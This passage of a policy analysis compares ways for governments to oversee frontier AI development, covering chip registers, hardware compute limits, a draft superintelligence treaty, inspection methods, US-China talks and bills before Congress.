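Market access gives the United States and China less influence over each other's developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing cannot threaten to exclude them. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away may earn too little in Europe to fear a fine. The EU could stop European companies from offering the model, but it could not stop a user from running a downloaded copy.

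Like the EU's carbon border levy, a market rule applies only to what a company sells. A developer could offer an older, evaluated model in Europe while using a stronger one internally, and the AI Act exempts most research before release. The developer's home government is better placed to regulate internal use. California's SB 53 begins to do this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Congress is considering bills that would grant stronger powers.

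### Weights, hosted access and developers on the six tests

| Test | Weights | Hosted access | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Moderate while the weights are closed, almost none after publication | Strong for one provider's model, weak if another model can do the same | Good for the few frontier developers, if their home governments act |
| Visibility | Poor: a copy leaves little trace | Good for the provider, poor for outsiders without access to its records | Moderate: audits and reports help, but internal work is easy to hide |
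| Fit | Good for preventing theft, weak for ensuring safe use | Good for misuse by customers, weak for dangers inside the laboratory | Strong: the law can require the testing or reporting itself |
| Authority | Weak: the United States has repealed its only general control | Strong in practice, disputed in American law | Strong in the EU and China; American states have small penalties |
| Staying power | Three to seven months for a given ability, on current lags | Good for new frontier models, short for abilities that open models soon match | Good while frontier training needs large companies |
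| Reciprocity | Absent today, and hard to verify | Partial: the June order restrained an American company, but no rival government accepted a similar limit | Partial: the EU treats all developers alike, but the United States and China have no matching duties |

The duty to test models is best placed on developers, because the company that makes a model can carry out the testing and be held responsible for it. If a developer sells hosted access to its model, suspending that access can be a quick penalty. For weights, the useful commitments are to secure the file and test the model before publication.

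## Agreements that join several control points

The duty to test a model belongs with its developer, but foreign governments often have no way to punish a developer that fails to do so. If a Chinese developer skipped an agreed test, American officials could not fine it or suspend hosted access to a model that runs only on the developer's own machines, but they could withhold its next chips. An agreement can therefore set a duty at one control point and attach the penalty to another.

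For this to work, whoever inspects the developer or data centre must report the findings to the governments that control the supply, and those governments must have promised to act on them. Nuclear suppliers have a similar arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects and the exporters can stop deliveries.

### Two checks on one rule

A second control point also gives inspectors another chance to catch a breach. If one check detects a breach with probability p₁ and another, independent check detects it with probability p₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is

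p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose data-centre inspections would reveal 30% of secret training runs and a chip register would reveal 40%. If the two detect runs independently, a violator escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, so together they catch 58%. Suppose also that the violator gains 10 units from the run and loses 20 if caught. The expected loss is 6 with inspections alone and 8 with the register alone, both less than the gain, so neither measure is enough to deter the violator. Using both raises the expected loss to 11.6, which is enough.

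The benefit shrinks if both checks fail for the same reason. Suppose both rely on one list of chips, and half of all violators use chips missing from it. To catch 30% and 40% of all violators, the checks must catch 60% and 80% of those using listed chips. Together they catch 92% of that half, or 46% of the total, and the expected loss drops to 9.2. If 60% of violators use unlisted chips, the two checks together catch 40%, no more than the register catches alone. A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different records, such as memory deliveries, electricity use or employee testimony.

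More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers, the two together flag almost 10%. If every alarm led to the full penalty, cheating would add just under 10 units to a developer's expected loss, and cheating would be profitable again. An alarm should therefore trigger a closer inspection, with a penalty only if inspectors confirm the breach.

### Chips in return for oversight

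Belfield divides the work among three institutions. National regulators would require developers to give notice of frontier training runs, assess the risks beforehand and let outsiders test the models. An International AI Agency would write common standards, audit compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standards could buy the chips again.

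The agreement could begin with a register built from reports by Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it, so each company would have a reason to check its customers. Belfield thinks countries could not avoid the penalty for long by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restrictions would cover less than 1% of high-end chips.

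An export ban can punish countries that import chips, but it would be hard to use against the United States. American companies design most accelerators, and Taiwan, which makes them, is unlikely to penalise the country that protects it. Whether the United States kept its promise would therefore depend on American regulators and courts.

Belfield expects the agency to start with US allies and without China, because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Starting without China would make the agency easier to set up, but it would leave out the only country besides the US that trains many frontier models. The agency might also take too long to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not have its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, and an AI agency could lose much of its hold over the chip supply during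 a similar delay.

### A limit built into the hardware

Al Ramiah and colleagues would try to make prohibited training runs impossible, reducing the need to punish them afterwards. Under their "Compute Pause Button", chips would stop after a set number of calculations or need a renewable licence to keep working. Registers and identity checks would show who held the chips, while export controls and production quotas would limit the supply. The paper compares this to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying workers. Auditors then look for evasion.

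The paper suggests that an expert panel account for better algorithms by lowering the limit when a new model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier ones needed.

Prevention would avoid the delays that weaken most penalties, since the violator would never finish the run. But the hardware is still years from being ready, and renewable licences would give whoever issued them power over other countries' essential services, which is also the objection to remote off-switches.

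### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contains the full text of a treaty that would stop progress towards AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that such AI could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

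The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Developers could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. They could keep running the models they already had.

Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspection. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so owners could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap. A group of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even with efficient training.

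Such a low limit requires extremely good chip accounting. Under the assumptions used earlier for chip registers, 80 H100s, or 0.0004% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, could finish a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They also propose interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

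The draft sets its limit to leave a margin of safety, so a run slightly above it might do no harm. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This restriction seems the hardest to enforce, because a few people can work on a new algorithm with ordinary computers. It would also be very unpopular with researchers.

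An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. It could call for sanctions or order a country to give up hardware. As a last resort, member states could sabotage, seize or bomb a data centre used for forbidden development.

Like the WTO's appointment rule, the consensus rule lets one country block a decision. Either country could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site on the other's territory, to be carried out at 24 hours' notice, but the accused country could veto it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council votes against it. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but it would need more than two council members, because with only two the requesting country could always push an inspection through.

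The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China gather their own intelligence and act on it alone. But the main penalty either could impose on the other would be to resume the race or attack a nuclear power's data centres. Neither could threaten an attack lightly, so the other might not believe the threat.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its AI chips and chipmaking tools. A government leaving to compete in AI development would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that let each side disable the other's clusters, or data centres in third countries that could seize them.

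### Pax Silica and the supply club

States could instead build on an existing group. Pax Silica is an American initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. By February 2026, signatories to its declaration included Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part in the launch without signing.

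The declaration is a statement of shared aims, mostly about investment, trusted suppliers and protecting sensitive technology. It does not require anyone to test a model or admit inspectors. Its members could turn it into a safety club by making access to chips conditional on inspections, much as Nordhaus's climate club would make access to markets conditional on a carbon price. But a country that already has the benefits of membership has less reason to accept a new duty, so the condition would probably have to apply to future chip deliveries.

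| Design | What members promise | What others verify | Who punishes | What happens if a country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's three institutions | Regulate frontier training to a common standard | National regulation, large data centres and chip movements | Chip-exporting states | It loses access to new chips |
| Pause button | Keep training below a set amount of computation | Chips, their owners and their use | The hardware blocks the run; regulators can fine owners or seize chips | Its chips stay capped unless it can defeat the hardware |
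| Draft superintelligence treaty | Stop large training runs and restrict AI research | Clusters above 16 H100s, chip production and researchers | The Executive Council, or members acting alone | It must give up its chips and may face attack |
| Pax Silica | Cooperate on supply | Nothing about AI safety | Nobody | It faces no set penalty |

### What inspectors could verify now

All the proposals except Pax Silica need ways to check what other countries are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and found that most of the technical ones needed years of research. They were still fairly optimistic, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

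| Claim to verify | Possible with current methods | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where their owner says they are | Visits, chip counts and security cameras | Location signals that a state cannot forge |
| Nobody is using them for a large training run | Records of chip use, inspections and limits on network connections | Repeating sample jobs in a data centre both sides trust; tamper-proof monitoring processors |
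| Test results belong to the model in use | Early forms of secure hardware | Hardware that resists a state's experts, and more reliable safety tests |

Limits on network connections look especially useful. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. Inspectors could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The group could then serve users but not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, although inspectors would have to visit to check that nobody had added a cable.

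A data centre's operator could also try to show that there was no time for a secret run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million. The operator would have to account for 92% of the hours to rule out such a run, and for more than 99% to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the operators of ten such data centres each accounted for 95% of their hours, the unexplained hours would total about 44 million, enough for six runs of 10²⁵ FLOP if a developer could split each run across sites.

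Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A cheaper option is to adapt the counters that track calculations on H100s. Ansari considers this the weakest design against someone determined to cheat, because the chip's own software can reach the counters and Nvidia designed them to find faults.

A treaty signed soon would therefore need many human inspectors, and both sides have historical reasons to resist them. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to inspections obstructed Cold War arms control, and that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. Yet rivals can overcome such objections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I nuclear treaty in 1991, and Scher and colleagues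 count hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

### Would the United States and China bind themselves?

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have not publicly discussed limits on themselves. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or a limit on training.

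*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. The leaders' public positions differed. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Xi said AI should remain "under human control", which is compatible with almost any policy.

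The next round of U.S.-China AI talks was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to compare methods for testing advanced models. That could eventually help them write a standard that inspectors in both countries could use.

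The staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their treaty puts secure channels and advance notice of large training runs well before any binding limit. By that plan's stages, the talks are at an early stage.

Under a binding limit, the United States would have to admit inspectors and give up a lead that Scher and colleagues put at about six months in 2025, and China would have to accept the limit while it was still behind. Each would accept only if it valued the other's restraint more than its own freedom to continue. A duty to give notice of large training runs and test the models for a few agreed dangers would require both to give up much less than a ban would, so they are more likely to agree to it.

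### The bills before Congress

American law currently gives a president little to offer China, because it places few safety duties on frontier developers. Three proposals in Congress would change that. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

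| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

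The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty would need, because resident evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but to enact the bill they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

Any of these laws would bind American developers whatever China did, which some legislators will see as unilateral restraint. But it would also let American negotiators offer China a chance to check existing rules, which is easier than promising new ones. Congress could also write a stricter limit that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one and admits inspectors. Similarly, the MATCH Act would lift American export restrictions on allies that adopt matching controls.

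China would still worry that the next American president might abandon the agreement. A formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and a president can abandon a less formal agreement fairly easily, as the two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement show.

### Can a tool of denial also reward safety?

Chinese officials have a strong argument against linking chips to safety. Washington has spent four years using chip controls to hold back Chinese AI. An American offer of chips in return for inspections might therefore be a way to learn where China's data centres are and how well its factories work before imposing more restrictions. Even a sincere offer would give the United States a new threat to make in any later dispute over trade or Taiwan.

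Belfield replies that the controls have support from both American parties and will probably continue whether or not anyone proposes a safety agreement. China currently has no path to the most advanced chips, and an agreement would give it one. This reasonably answers the charge that the agreement would be more hostile than the present policy, but it does less to show why China should believe the offer.

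The United States could make the offer more believable by proceeding in small steps, releasing a fixed number of accelerators after each completed inspection, so that neither side had to trust the other with much at once. If the United States stopped delivering, China could stop the inspections. China would still have revealed something about the sites already inspected, and the United States could not take back the chips it had delivered, so the first exchanges should probably involve data centres that both governments already know about.

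Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers China more than Belfield's plan does. Sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, as long as officials could track the chips. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States could veto an EUV machine for SMIC, and China could veto one for a TSMC factory in Arizona. American and Taiwanese companies would find China's veto very hard to accept, but it would show China that the rule applied to both sides.

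### Countries that hold no control point

Most countries neither make an essential part of the supply chain nor train frontier models. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns of a "two-tier AI landscape" in which some countries control the technology and others follow their rules. He proposes that governments recognise one another's safety certificates and require developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test their models. A country with few experts would then not have to evaluate every model itself, but it would have to trust whoever issued the certificate.

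The draft superintelligence treaty would create a sharp division of this kind. The United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves, while other members could recommend amendments that the Executive Council would not have to adopt. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The owners of those models could keep using them, but a country that started later could not train an equivalent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides states that already had nuclear weapons from those that did not.

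These countries also have different interests. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are buying many chips, and Belfield expects them to resent any limit on access. A country with no large data centres would give up very little by accepting inspections and would gain some protection from accidents and misuse elsewhere.

The leading powers would need other countries' cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A company could also move its work to a country with weak rules, as Marwala points out. Export controls could make that harder, but they would work better if the host government cooperated.

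Belfield would give his international agency a duty to spread the benefits of AI as well as police its risks, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. In 2024, a French government commission proposed a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. An agreement could also guarantee members hosted access to models they may no longer train themselves, and include people from developing countries among its inspectors. Without benefits like these, a government that earns rent from hosting one foreign-owned data centre would have little reason to let inspectors in.
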